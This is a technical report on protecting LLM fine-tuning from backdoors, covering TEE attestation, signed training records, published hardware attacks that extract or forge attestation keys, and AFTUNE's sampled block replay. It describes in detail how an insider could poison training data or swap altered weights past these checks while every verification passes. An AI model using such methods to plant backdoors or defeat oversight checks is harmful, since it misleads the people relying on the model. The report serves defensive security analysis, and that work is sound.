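The random seed is the number that determines the order of the training examples and other random choices. Fixing it prevents the provider from running the job many times and keeping the result it likes best.

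When the job finishes, the training program hashes the new weights and signs a statement of the form

Sign(h_output, h_base, h_data, h_settings, m, job number)

The serving system accepts a checkpoint only if its hash appears in such a statement and the statement's other entries match an approved job. The statement can be trusted only if the approved program alone holds the signing key. The program can create a key pair inside the TEE and include a hash of the public key in its attestation report. Alternatively, the broker can issue the key, as EnclaveX's broker does after checking the virtual machine and GPUs.

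Who controls the broker matters as much as the policy. If the provider administers it, an employee can add a second training program to the permitted list and obtain the key through the normal process. EnclaveX runs its broker in a separate TEE, and the customer verifies the broker by attestation before sending it a policy. The customer could instead run the broker on its own computers.

Key release also protects only secrets. A company with proprietary weights can prevent anyone from fine-tuning them outside the approved process, because nobody else can decrypt them. The insurer's base model is open-weight, so the provider's employee can download a copy and fine-tune it on any computer. The useful control in this case is the signed statement, which the employee's version would lack.

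### The insurer's job

In the hypothetical insurer's case, the process could run as follows.

1. Two people at the insurer sign a manifest, a short file with the hashes of the base model, the 2,048 claims, the settings and the training program.
2. The insurer encrypts the claims, uploads them and gives the key to a broker that it controls.
3. The provider starts a confidential virtual machine with a GPU. The CPU measures the virtual machine, which then checks the GPU.
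4. The broker sends a nonce, and the virtual machine returns the signed reports. These include a hash of the public keys that it has just created.
5. The broker compares the reports with the manifest. If they match, it sends the data key in a form that only this virtual machine can decrypt.
6. The training program loads the base model and the claims into protected memory, hashes both and stops if either hash differs from the manifest.
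7. It trains for 128 steps, hashes the finished weights and signs the statement.
8. The serving program hashes the weights as it loads them and refuses to start unless the hash appears in the statement for this job.

The contractor succeeds if his 40 false claims are already in the file when his colleagues approve it. Every hash then matches, the broker releases the key, and the hardware protects the poisoned run from interference. The insurer ends up with a backdoored model and a valid signed record of how it was made. If the contractor instead edits the file after approval, training stops at step 6, and if he submits a job that nobody approved, he gets no key at step 5. The TEE therefore forces him to get his examples past the screeners and approvers, but it can't help them recognise a false claim.

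The storage administrator has a harder task. He can overwrite the encrypted claims, the base model or the finished checkpoint, but the altered file will fail at step 6 or step 8. He can also delete files and cause delays. His best remaining option is to disable the check at step 8, so the insurer needs attestation of the serving program as well as the training program.

If an upstream supplier put the garage rule in the base model, the hash check does not detect it, because the insurer computed its expected hash from the backdoored file. A file that a download site swapped after the insurer recorded the hash would fail at step 6. Suppliers of the training software can also introduce a backdoor. If a malicious library is already in the program when the insurer approves it, the hardware includes the library in the measurement and the job runs as usual. Ordinary bugs are also a risk, and NVIDIA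 says that its design does not cover vulnerabilities in applications. For example, some checkpoint formats can contain code that runs when a program opens the file. A supplier could use such a file to take over the training program after the hardware has measured it.

The provider's employee can no longer add 40 false claims for a minute and then delete them, because he can't change the file without changing its hash, and he can't reach the copy in protected memory. He can run his own version of the job outside the TEE, but the serving program will reject the unsigned result. The provider could still answer the insurer's staff with a different model if nobody attests the serving computer. The provider also has physical possession of the machine, so it could try to attack the hardware.

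### How much slower training becomes

Confidential computing adds little overhead to a GPU's calculations but more to moving data between chips, because the hardware has to encrypt whatever leaves one chip and decrypt it on the next. Published measurements of this overhead differ enormously.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, studied the most common way to train on several GPUs. Each GPU holds a full copy of the model and works on different examples, and the GPUs then combine their gradients so that all the copies stay the same. They pass the gradients around a ring in pieces. With n GPUs and k exchanges per training step, each GPU performs

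4 × k × (n − 1)

encryption and authentication operations. GPT-2 XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, needed 142 exchanges per step, which comes to 1,704 operations on four GPUs. A step took 41.6 times as long as it did without protection. The average across six models was 8.68 times as long.

Much of this slowdown came from sending many small messages. Combining the gradients into larger messages reduced the slowdown for GPT-2 XL on four GPUs from 41.6 times to 3.03 times. Another method, which divides the model between the GPUs instead of copying it to each one, made a training step on two GPUs only 21 per cent slower.

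In 2026, Asad and Grunseid measured how much confidential mode slows training on newer hardware, using one server with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs. They ran paired tests that differed only in whether the mode was on. Training a 41-billion-parameter model took 13 per cent longer with it on.

| Training run | GPUs | Encryption between GPUs | Time compared with an unprotected run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues: GPT-2 XL, default messages | 4 | Emulated | 41.6 times |
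| Lee and colleagues: GPT-2 XL, larger messages | 4 | Emulated | 3.03 times |
| Lee and colleagues: GPT-2 XL, larger messages | 2 | Emulated | 1.62 times |
| Asad and Grunseid: 41 billion parameters, 16-bit numbers | 8 | NVIDIA hardware | 1.13 times |
| Asad and Grunseid: 41 billion parameters, 8-bit numbers | 8 | NVIDIA hardware | 1.24 times |
| Asad and Grunseid: about 43 billion parameters, only some active for each token | 8 | NVIDIA hardware | 1.11 times |

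The most important difference is that Lee and colleagues emulated encryption, while Asad and Grunseid used NVIDIA's own. NVIDIA had not yet released drivers for protected training on several GPUs, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption programs for the GPU. When they compared these with a real H100, a Hopper GPU, training times for language models differed by only 1.3 per cent on average. But they used a single GPU for that test, so they could not check their estimate of the overhead of traffic between GPUs. On the B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that encryption slowed that traffic by only about 10 to 18 per cent.

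GPT-2 XL was also an unfavourable case because each GPU processed one example per step, so it did little computing between exchanges of the full set of gradients. The 2026 figures are the better guide to current hardware, but they come from one server and from authors at Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in confidential computing.

The slowdown is harder to estimate for training on one GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction the CPU sends to a B200 takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. A training step for the insurer takes about half a second. If it involved 5,000 such instructions and none of the delay overlapped with computing, the step would take about 0.06 seconds, or 12 per cent, longer. This is a rough estimate, because the number of instructions depends on the training software.

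In measurements of models in use on a single GPU, the slowdown from confidential mode varied greatly with the software. With standard serving software, Asad and Grunseid found that a B200 produced 34 to 39 per cent fewer tokens per second in confidential mode. With software adapted to that mode, a different model slowed by less than 1 per cent in most tests. Schambach and colleagues measured an overhead of 35 to 63 per cent on an H200, a later Hopper GPU. NVIDIA advertises up to 98 per cent of normal speed, also for using a model rather than training one.

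With the 13 per cent overhead, the insurer's job would take 71 seconds instead of 62.8. At the transfer speeds that Asad and Grunseid report, loading the 16-gigabyte base model onto the GPU would take about 4.6 seconds instead of 0.3. They did not measure how long it takes to start a confidential virtual machine and attest it. For a job of about a minute, that startup time could matter more than the slower training.

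### Whether whole training runs fit inside a TEE

Jin and colleagues argue that running an entire fine-tuning job inside a TEE is impractical for large models, for three reasons. A large model exceeds the memory of a single TEE, especially during training, when the optimiser and gradients also need space. TEEs also limit performance, and support for them is inconsistent across kinds of AI chip. Their system therefore trains on ordinary hardware and checks small parts of the run in a TEE afterwards.

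The memory argument is weaker for current GPUs than for older CPU enclaves. A B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, and the confidential mode reserves only 0.7 gigabytes. A common method of full fine-tuning needs about 16 bytes per weight for the weights, gradients and optimiser. The insurer's 8-billion-parameter model would therefore need 128 gigabytes, before counting the temporary results of each step, so the job could fit on one GPU. Eight B200s have room for about 90 billion parameters on the same basis. LoRA needs far less memory per weight. It should also reduce the overhead that Lee and colleagues found, since the GPUs exchange gradients only for the adapter, although their study did not test this.

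The claim is stronger for the largest models. By this estimate, full fine-tuning of a trillion-parameter model would need about 16,000 gigabytes of memory, or 11 servers with eight B200s each. Confidential mode blocks the fast method GPUs use to exchange data between servers, so every message must pass through both servers' CPUs. Lee and colleagues expect the CPUs' encryption to become the main bottleneck in this setup. Asad and Grunseid measured only a single server, so their results do not test this. NVIDIA's latest generation of GPUs, Rubin, may raise the limit. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs can form one protected domain with almost normal performance, but the company gives no measurements for training.

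Jin and colleagues are still right that support for TEEs is inconsistent, and a provider that trains on chips without a TEE can't offer this protection. But "impractical" is too strong a word for a company that fine-tunes a model of 8 or even 40 billion parameters on recent NVIDIA hardware.

### Who uses attested hardware

Most of the named uses involve running deployed models. NVIDIA's list of customers includes Apple, which plans to use NVIDIA's confidential GPUs to answer Apple Intelligence requests, and Deepgram, which uses the technology to protect its speech models and customers' audio. Dell and SpaceXAI use it to protect model weights and company data on customers' premises. NVIDIA says the technology can also protect training data and fine-tuning datasets, but none of these examples involves training.

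Lee and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offered confidential virtual machines, and that Microsoft had recently added NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. Corvex (2026), a smaller AI cloud company, announced in March that it was running B200 systems in production with attestation of both CPUs and GPUs. Corvex also sells a service that releases a model owner's decryption keys only to attested machines, which it describes as a product for running models, not training them.

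CoreWeave, a large provider of AI computing, announced in October 2026 that customers could require attestation before their systems release a key. It plans to add NVIDIA's protection for data in use, starting with some of its servers that run without a hypervisor. Lambda, another AI cloud company, lets customers use a server's TPM for attestation. A TPM is a security chip that can record which software a machine started with. It does not encrypt the machine's memory, so it offers less protection against someone who controls the machine.

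Google comes closest to explicitly offering fine-tuning inside a trusted execution environment. In April 2025 it announced that customers could run its Gemini models on confidential Blackwell GPUs in their own data centres. According to IT-Online's *Nvidia brings agentic AI reasoning to Google Cloud* (2025), nobody else would be able to view or modify customers' prompts or fine-tuning data. The announcement does not mention a signed record linking a tuned model to the data used to tune it.

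These examples show that companies sell TEEs mainly as a way to keep weights and data secret, though some AI laboratories could be training inside them without announcing it. A customer who wants protection against backdoors should therefore ask the provider whether the training job itself runs on attested hardware, and whether the result comes with a signature that covers the base model, data and settings.

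## Attacks on trusted hardware

The main evidence about how the insurer's protected job ran is a report signed by a chip in the provider's building. That evidence depends on assumptions about the chip, its firmware, the training program and the building. Since 2025, researchers have broken several of these assumptions on Intel and AMD server processors.

### What a TEE takes for granted

| Assumption | What an attacker can do if it fails |
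|---|---|
| The chip isolates the job as its designers intended | Read the weights and training data, or change them during training |
| The chip's signing keys stay secret | Forge an attestation report for a program that never ran |
| The firmware has the latest fixes | Use a known flaw to read, alter or forge |
| The approved program has no exploitable bugs | Take over the job from inside while the measurement stays correct |
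| Nobody attacks the hardware in physical ways that the manufacturer excludes | Read or change memory, and sometimes extract signing keys |

An attacker who reads the weights does the insurer little harm because its base model is public, but the training file contains customers' personal details. An attacker who alters the weights during training could plant the garage rule. Forgery is the most serious failure for fine-tuning control because the attacker can ignore the protected job and run a different one.

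Suppose the provider's employee has extracted a signing key. He sets up an unprotected server. When the insurer's key broker sends its nonce, he uses the extracted key to sign a report containing that nonce, the expected measurement and the hash of a public key he generated. If the GPU's report also passes, the broker sends him the key to the training data. He adds the 40 false claims and trains the model. He then signs a statement that pairs the approved hashes of the base model, data and settings with the hash of his backdoored weights. The serving program accepts the checkpoint, and the insurer's record of the training run looks valid even though that run never took place.

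### Attacks through the memory slots

A server's main memory sits in modules that plug into slots. An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a module and its slot, where it can record or redirect the signals. The processor encrypts these signals, but current server chips from Intel and AMD do so deterministically:

C = E_K(a, P)

As long as the key K stays the same, writing the same data P to the same memory address a always gives the same encrypted result C. If one location only ever holds "pay" or "refer", an eavesdropper who has once matched each word to its encrypted form can read every later value there without the key.

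*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that Intel's older SGX chips for personal computers resisted such attacks by varying the encryption at every write. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel changed the design for servers so that it could protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. The insurer's 16-gigabyte model would not have fitted in the older chips' protected memory.

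Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure* recounts how two teams published attacks on the server design within days of each other in 2025. Both attacks worked on DDR4, an older type of server memory, and used interposers that cost between $50 and $1,000, according to Keysight (2025). WireTap only observes memory traffic, building a dictionary of encrypted values and using it to read data that Intel's SGX should protect. Battering RAM, which works against both SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, redirects protected addresses to memory that the attacker controls, so it can also corrupt data or restore an old copy. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, puts the cost of the device at less than 50 euros. Intel acknowledges that attackers could use either method to target SGX attestation keys.

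TEE.fail extended the listening attack to DDR5, the newer type of memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts. They extracted an Intel attestation key by watching a single signing operation on a machine that passed Intel's checks as fully up to date. With that key they could sign SGX or TDX reports on any computer.

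On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the same team extracted a signing key from a standard cryptographic library running inside a confidential virtual machine. They do not report extracting AMD's own attestation keys. A similar attack could still compromise fine-tuning, because the training program also keeps a key in protected memory to sign its final statement. Someone who stole that key could sign a false statement without forging any attestation.

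An interposer in a memory slot doesn't reach the GPU's own memory, where most of the training takes place. But the training file and the finished checkpoint both pass through main memory, and an attacker who can write there could change either. Intel states that its server memory encryption offers "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities", which qualifies Asad and Grunseid's statement that the hardware detects corrupted or outdated memory.

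Researchers disclosed another hardware attack, DDRop, in September 2026. According to The Hacker News (2026), it breaks the memory protection of both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP by silently dropping writes. The old value stays in memory while the program continues as if it had stored the new one.

### Borrowing another machine's GPU report

TEE.fail also defeated NVIDIA's GPU attestation without extracting a key from a GPU. Chuang and colleagues took a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own. They then ran GPU workloads, including a web interface for a language model, without TEE protection and still passed NVIDIA's check.

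This worked because software inside the CPU's protected virtual machine normally checks the GPU and links it to that virtual machine. If an attacker can forge the CPU's report, the customer cannot know whether this software ran. The GPU's report still shows that a genuine, protected GPU exists somewhere, but the insurer's job may be running on a different GPU. The employee in the insurer's case could use the same method to complete his forgery.

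### Attacks that need no physical access

The provider's administrators control the hypervisor and the firmware files, and several recent attacks on AMD processors need only that control. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, attacked the secret from which an AMD chip derives its attestation keys. AMD designed these keys so that a flaw in old firmware would not endanger newer versions. The chip starts from a root secret s₂₅₅ and hashes it repeatedly:

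s_(i−1) = H(s_i)

In simplified form, firmware version i receives a key derived from a secret s_i, and hashing each secret gives the secret for the version below it. The hash cannot be reversed, so someone who steals s₁₀ can compute s₉ but not s₁₁. Someone who obtains s₂₅₅ can compute all the others.

Shen and Qin obtained the root secret on Milan, the first generation of AMD's EPYC server chips with SEV-SNP. They used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the chip's security processor. That code could not read the secret, but it could change individual bits of it. By changing one bit at a time, restarting the machine and checking whether the key derived from the secret had changed, they could recover all 256 bits. They could then forge an attestation report for any firmware version, including one that fixed the flaw.

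AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes the first step as a legacy attack that is impossible on firmware from 2021 onwards. When Shen and Qin reported the second step, AMD replied that it needed no action because it depended on the first. This reply does not account for a provider reinstalling the old firmware, which the permanent start-up code in these chips cannot block. The customer would still see a report for the newest version. Shen and Qin demonstrated their attack only on Milan, so a customer can avoid it by refusing that generation.

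Other attacks do not extract the signing keys. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes how the host can misdirect traffic inside the processor as it starts, so that the security processor sets up the protection incorrectly. The host can then read and write the virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation report. Tom's Hardware reports a success rate of 100 per cent. *Staleus* (2026) describes an attack that lets a malicious hypervisor read and write the memory of a virtual machine that has passed every attestation check. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* attributes this to a setting that can make the security processor read outdated data. *StackWarp* (2026) describes how a host can break a protected program's integrity by changing the pointer the program uses to track its temporary data.

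The table compares the attacks for which the sources give the clearest account of attestation.

| Attack | Access needed | Products affected | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Physical | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Intel keys within reach |
| Battering RAM | Physical | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Intel keys within reach |
| TEE.fail | Physical | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Intel key extracted; NVIDIA report borrowed |
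| Shen and Qin's attack | Control of the host and its firmware | AMD EPYC Milan | AMD root secret extracted |
| FABRICKED | Control of the host | AMD SEV-SNP | AMD reports forged |
| Staleus | Control of the host | AMD SEV-SNP | Genuine report, but the host can alter the job |

Manufacturers can fix many software flaws, and attestation can then confirm the fix. After one flaw in how its chips check microcode (low-level processor instructions), AMD issued an update that a customer can verify through the attestation report. But fixes can be slow to reach customers. The Hacker News reports that AMD listed fixes dated 12 August for two further attacks, Mior and Skyfall, but planned to give server makers the platform firmware only in November and December. Customers then have to wait for their server maker's update. Until the insurer's provider installs it, a broker would have to either refuse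 every job on those machines or accept a known risk.

### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD do not treat the physical attacks as flaws in their products. Intel's short announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains the company's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. Intel had also declined to list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. AMD plans no mitigation either, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* takes the same position on the kind of redirection that Battering RAM uses. NVIDIA also treats sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope.

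AMD set these limits in 2020 and Intel in 2021, before the attacks appeared. The limits make sense for a customer who trusts the provider as a company but worries about hackers or other tenants, because locks and guards keep those people away from the memory slots.

They make much less sense when the provider is the suspect, because the provider owns the server, employs the technicians and controls physical access. Cloud companies sell confidential computing as protection from themselves, and some customers rely on it for that. Chuang and colleagues attacked BuilderNet, a system for the Ethereum cryptocurrency that handles millions of dollars a month and uses TDX so that users don't have to trust its operators. They showed that an operator could extract secrets and trade ahead of users without detection.

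In their reply, the manufacturers also overestimate the protection that a well-guarded data centre provides. An attacker who extracts an Intel key from one machine can use it to sign a report on any other. The provider's employee could buy a suitable server, extract its key at home and use the key at work, without opening a server in the data centre. Guards at the data centre would not prevent this if the insurer's broker accepts any genuine Intel chip.

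A TEE still makes sabotage harder for an administrator at the provider who has a password but no signing key, interposer or unpatched software flaw to exploit. But the insurer can't rely on attestation alone to rule out sabotage by a provider willing to modify its own hardware.

### Designs that shield only part of a model

Some designs avoid the speed and memory limits of a TEE by keeping only a small part of the calculation inside it and sending the large matrix multiplications to an unprotected GPU. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, February 2026) showed that a common shortcut in these designs breaks both secrecy and integrity, even if the TEE itself is perfect.

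To hide an input x from the GPU, the TEE adds secret noise m. The GPU multiplies the sum by the weight matrix W, and the TEE subtracts the effect of the noise:

W(x + m) − Wm = Wx

The difficulty is that computing Wm takes as much work as computing Wx. If the TEE chose fresh noise for every request, it would have to do the heavy multiplication that it was trying to hand over. The designs therefore prepare K noise vectors and their products with W in advance, and mix them anew each time:

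m = α₁m₁ + α₂m₂ + … + α_K m_K

The coefficients α are random, but the vectors don't change. If K is 2, every possible m lies on a single plane, however many dimensions the model's internal state has. An attacker who watches enough requests can use linear algebra to find that plane, or its equivalent for a larger K. In a design called TransLinkGuard, this attack revealed the secret reordering that hid the weights. Recovering the secrets of one layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model took about six minutes. The model has 32 layers, so at that rate all of them would take a little over three hours.

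The same shortcut breaks the integrity checks in two other designs, Soter and TSQP. Their TEEs mix test inputs with the real ones and compare the GPU's results on the tests with known answers. But each test combines the same ten prepared vectors, so an attacker can learn to recognise the tests, answer them correctly and alter everything else. A provider could use this to make the insurer's model recommend payment for bay nine while every check passed.

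These designs only run finished models, but a fine-tuning system that reused precomputed secrets in this way would have the same weakness. Saini and colleagues' attack does not apply to a job that runs entirely on protected CPUs and GPUs. A buyer therefore needs to know which calculations a "TEE-protected" service performs inside the TEE.

### What can change after launch

*Staleus* shows that a host can change a program's memory after launch while the launch measurement remains correct. An input that exploits a bug can also make a program damage its own memory. For example, a training program might reserve space for a short file name and write past the end when it receives a long one. The extra text can overwrite other data or redirect the program to run an attacker's instructions.

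*EXIA*, presented by Huang, Kao and colleagues at a security conference in February 2026, proposes measuring everything that enters the program after launch. A more privileged component inside the TEE receives each input, adds its hash to a running record and then passes the input to the program. The record depends on the order of the inputs, so the host can't rearrange or repeat them unnoticed. The component keeps the record where the program can't alter it, even if the program is compromised. When the job ends, the customer computes the record it should have produced and compares that with the actual record.

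EXIA suits fine-tuning better than most uses of a TEE because it works only if the verifier knows all the inputs, and the insurer knows its 2,048 claims and its settings. If the host slipped in an extra message to exploit a bug, the records would differ. The prototype slowed training by 0.47 per cent for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, and by between 0.44 and 5.89 per cent for two small image-recognition models. The insurer's model is about 65 times the size of the largest of these, so its overhead could be quite different.

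Huang and colleagues assume that the processor works correctly and exclude physical attacks, so EXIA's record would not show a write that DDRop dropped. They also treat a bug triggered by an expected input as a reliability problem, such as a crash. This understates the risk if an upstream supplier has hidden an exploit in the base model's file, because the insurer's expected record would include that file too.

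### Tying the report to a known machine

The employee with a server at home succeeds because an ordinary attestation does not show who holds the machine. Sakurai's TEE Anchor adds this information. Each chip has a unique identifier, and the organisation that runs the machine signs a certificate containing it. The customer checks the attestation, then compares its identifier with the one in the certificate. The manufacturer's certificate links each attestation key to its chip, so a key from the employee's home server can only produce reports for that server, which has no certificate from the provider.

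The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines. Sakurai's program also handles AMD and Arm chips, though he tested Arm only on an emulator. AMD's own version lets a registered cloud company sign reports with a company-specific key, but it is not clearly open to other organisations. Shen and Qin add that the chip's ordinary key protects this key on its way to the machine, so the ordinary key's weaknesses affect it too. Intel's own version is open to any owner but covers only Intel hardware. Another approach, using a TPM security chip, takes 300 to 550 milliseconds and has its own weaknesses.

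All of these methods show who vouches for a machine, but not that nobody has tampered with it. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines from the threat model. If the provider is the suspect, its certificate adds no evidence beyond the provider's own claim.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance comes closer to what the insurer needs. Several independent organisations verify where a machine is, sometimes by sending a witness, and add it to a shared registry by majority vote. Sakurai criticises this as costly, and it probably is for a company checking its own machines, but a customer who distrusts the provider gets independent verification for the money. A technician could still fit an interposer after the witness leaves, so the server would also need seals or cameras controlled by someone other than the provider.

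### Revocation, a second vendor and independent checks

Once someone discovers that a key has been stolen, the customer should quickly stop accepting it. The manufacturer may take time to revoke a key after the theft is reported. Sakurai's scheme lets the organisation withdraw its own certificate immediately, and checking the list of withdrawn certificates adds at most about a millisecond. But the machine in the TEE.fail attack was still fully trusted after the researchers had its key, so a theft may go unnoticed for months. The insurer should record which chip attested each fine-tuning job. If a chip later loses its certificate, the insurer can then find and retrain every model that depended on that chip.

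Newer hardware can also block some attacks. Intel recommends an integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors against redirection attacks such as Battering RAM. It doesn't claim that the mode prevents an interposer from observing memory traffic, and TEE.fail worked on fifth-generation Xeons. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the deterministic encryption in existing chips with an update.

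To reduce the risk from flaws that affect only one manufacturer's hardware, the insurer could run its job once on Intel and once on AMD, and accept the model only if the results agree. An attacker with FABRICKED could then falsify only the AMD run. But Battering RAM, TEE.fail and DDRop affect both manufacturers' hardware, and if one provider owns both machines, the same technician can reach both. Using two unrelated providers would give more protection than using two brands of processor in the same building. The GPUs in both runs would probably still come from NVIDIA.

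The insurer's job takes about a minute, so the insurer could also rent an ordinary GPU elsewhere, repeat the training and compare the weights. This check needs no TEE, although small differences in arithmetic between machines can make the weights differ slightly even if the provider was honest. Inspecting the finished model doesn't depend on the hardware that trained it either. A zero-knowledge proof would let the insurer check the calculation mathematically, even if the provider controlled every chip involved.

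## Proving that a fine-tuning run used the agreed data and settings

The insurer can check its provider's work by repeating the training elsewhere and comparing the weights, but a customer that fine-tunes a proprietary model such as GPT or Gemini has no access to the weights and needs evidence it can check without them.

The claim to prove is

θ_T = Train(θ₀, D, S)

where θ₀ is the base model, D the dataset, S the settings and θ_T the finished checkpoint. Before training, the two sides commit to θ₀, D and S by exchanging hashes, so neither can substitute something else later. The provider then commits to θ_T in the same way. The proof has to show that the agreed training program, starting from the committed inputs, produces the checkpoint with that hash. It would expose a provider that skipped half the training, and also the employee who briefly adds 40 false claims to the insurer's data.

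A 2021 scheme called Proof-of-Learning had the provider save checkpoints during training so that the customer could repeat some of the steps. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs Through Backdooring* (Zhang, Pal and colleagues, 2024) lists its weaknesses. The customer has to retrain the full model for several steps, which takes a lot of compute and means the scheme cannot be used with private models. The scheme must also tolerate small numerical differences between machines, and researchers later found attacks that exploit this tolerance. AFTUNE, built by Jin and colleagues, also repeats parts of the run, but in small pieces inside a TEE at the provider.

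### Dividing the run into blocks

A language model computes in layers. In each training step, numbers called activations pass forward through the layers to produce an answer, and gradients then pass back. AFTUNE treats the whole run as a grid of layers by training steps and cuts it into blocks, each covering four layers and eight steps by default. The insurer's job has 32 main layers and 128 steps, so it is divided into 8 by 16, or 128, blocks.

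The provider records only the values at the edges of each block. For every step, it saves the activations and gradients that enter and leave the block. It also saves the block's weights and the optimiser's state (the running averages that some training methods keep) at the start and end of the eight steps. Anyone with these values can recalculate everything inside the block. Neighbouring blocks share an edge, so the provider saves and hashes the values at each edge only once.

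The provider sends the hashes to the customer and keeps the much larger recorded data. Hashing millions of numbers in sequence would hold up the training, so AFTUNE cuts each array X into chunks of a few thousand numbers. The GPU hashes all the chunks at the same time, and the CPU then hashes the list of results:

H(X) = H(h₀ ‖ h₁ ‖ … ‖ h_(m−1))

The provider computes the hashes itself, so each hash only fixes what the provider claims, but the claims have to be consistent with each other. The claimed output of layers 1 to 4 is also the claimed input of layers 5 to 8, and the weights at the end of step 8 are the weights at the start of step 9. The provider cannot choose the starting data and weights for this job, because the insurer hashes its own insurance claims and their correct answers, and the provider must have published the hash of the base model before agreeing to any contract. If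 the finished weights are not the result of honest training, at least one block in the grid has an output that does not follow from its input.

### Replaying a block

Once the customer has all the hashes, it picks some blocks at random. For each one, a program inside a CPU's TEE does the following:

1. It loads the block's starting weights and optimiser state and checks them against the hashes.
2. For each step, it loads the recorded activations and gradients at the edges and checks those too.
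3. It runs the layers forward and backward and updates the weights.
4. It compares its results with the recorded ones, and the block fails if ‖ŷ − y‖ / ‖y‖ is greater than τ.

Here y is a recorded result, ŷ is the recalculated one, and τ is the tolerance for rounding differences. The customer learns only whether the block passed, so the weights stay secret. The TEE in Jin and colleagues' tests had 16 gigabytes of memory, too little to train the insurer's model but enough for a few layers.

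The provider must not know which blocks the customer will choose. If checking starts before training has finished, the provider can watch the TEE load the early blocks and guess which blocks the customer tends to check. Jin and colleagues therefore advise waiting until the run is over. The result also depends on the TEE's security, since a provider that can forge attestation reports could report a pass for any block.

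### The chance of catching an altered run

Suppose the provider has altered k blocks and the customer replays a share π of all blocks. Each altered block escapes the sample with a probability of 1 − π, so the customer catches at least one with a probability of about

1 − (1 − π)^k

In an example from Jin and colleagues, the provider has altered 100 of a run's 1,000 blocks, and the customer replays ten, or 1 per cent. The formula gives a 63 per cent chance that at least one of the ten was altered. An exact calculation, which accounts for the customer never picking the same block twice, gives about 65 per cent.

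Replaying a sample of the blocks works well against a provider that saves money by training less, because every skipped step affects a whole column of blocks. In a job the size of the insurer's, replaying 5 per cent of the blocks has a 99.3 per cent chance of catching a provider that skipped half the steps, and an 87.3 per cent chance of catching one that skipped a quarter.

Poisoned data affect fewer blocks. Jin and colleagues use the example of P-Trojan, a backdoor that Cui and colleagues designed to survive later training. The original experiment used 1,401 poisoned samples. With 16 samples per step and four steps per block, these take up at least 88 steps and so affect at least 22 input blocks, the blocks where data enter the model. A customer who replays 10 per cent of all input blocks has a chance of 1 − 0.9²², or about 90 per cent, of finding the poison.

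But an attacker may need fewer than 1,401 samples. The employee's 40 false claims would fit into three steps, all within one input block, so replaying 10 per cent of the input blocks would catch him only 10 per cent of the time. Three steps might not be enough to teach the model the garage rule. It would be more reliable for him to prepare the backdoor on another computer, changing the weights of only a few neighbouring layers, and swap in the altered weights at one point in the run. All the later blocks would pass because they were computed correctly from the altered weights.

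For a change confined to one block, k is 1 and the formula reduces to π. Jin and colleagues' figures include such a case, in which an attacker modifies 10 per cent of the model's parameters in a single step. Replaying half the blocks catches this change half the time. With two layers per block instead of four, the same change covers two blocks and the chance of catching it rises to about 75 per cent. Smaller blocks would not help against an edit like Zeng and colleagues' edit to seven neurons, because those neurons are all in one layer.

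Jin and colleagues argue that these figures understate the deterrent, since a provider caught once would permanently lose its customers' trust. This is convincing for a company that cheats to save money, because it must cheat on many jobs to save enough. If each altered job carries a 10 per cent risk of detection, the company has about a 10 per cent chance of altering 22 jobs without being caught. But a saboteur may need to alter only one job, and would then have a 90 per cent chance of escaping detection.

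A customer who fears sabotage should therefore replay every block, which Jin and colleagues suggest for the most cautious clients. Replaying only the input blocks, all 16 of them in the insurer's job, would take less computation and still catch any false claim letter. If the attacker changed only the recommended answers, the change might first show in the last layers, where the training program compares the model's output with the correct answer. The insurer would also need to replay the 16 blocks for those layers. Neither set would reveal an edit to the weights in the middle of the model.

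### What AFTUNE costs

Jin and colleagues measured AFTUNE's overhead on a job the size of the insurer's, which took 62.8 seconds without AFTUNE. The last two columns of the table are estimates based on their figures. These estimates include only the 32 main layers, with blocks replayed one after another.

| Layers and steps per block | Training time | Storage | Time to replay one block | Blocks | Time to replay all |
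|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 85.7 s (36% longer) | 201 GB | 21 s | 512 | 3.0 hours |
| 4 and 8 | 76.1 s (21% longer) | 146 GB | 48 s | 128 | 1.7 hours |
| 4 and 16 | 74.0 s (18% longer) | 131 GB | 76 s | 64 | 1.4 hours |

Hashing accounts for most of the extra training time because the GPU stops training while it hashes. The relative increase in training time was smaller for a larger model with 14 billion parameters, at 11 to 28 per cent. These tests used a simple optimiser that stores no running averages. With AdamW, which is more common, training with the middle block size took 33 per cent longer, storage rose to 207 gigabytes, and one block took 83 seconds to replay.

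The replays can run in parallel on several TEEs and don't occupy a GPU. However, the provider saves a full set of weights only at every eighth block boundary, so it may have to retrain from the nearest saved point to prepare a block for replay. Retraining took up to 15 seconds with the middle block size.

Storage could be a bigger obstacle than time. The records of a one-minute job take up about nine times as much space as the 16-gigabyte model, and they grow with the number of samples. A job with 100,000 samples would need roughly 7 terabytes. The provider has to keep all the records until the customer finishes checking.

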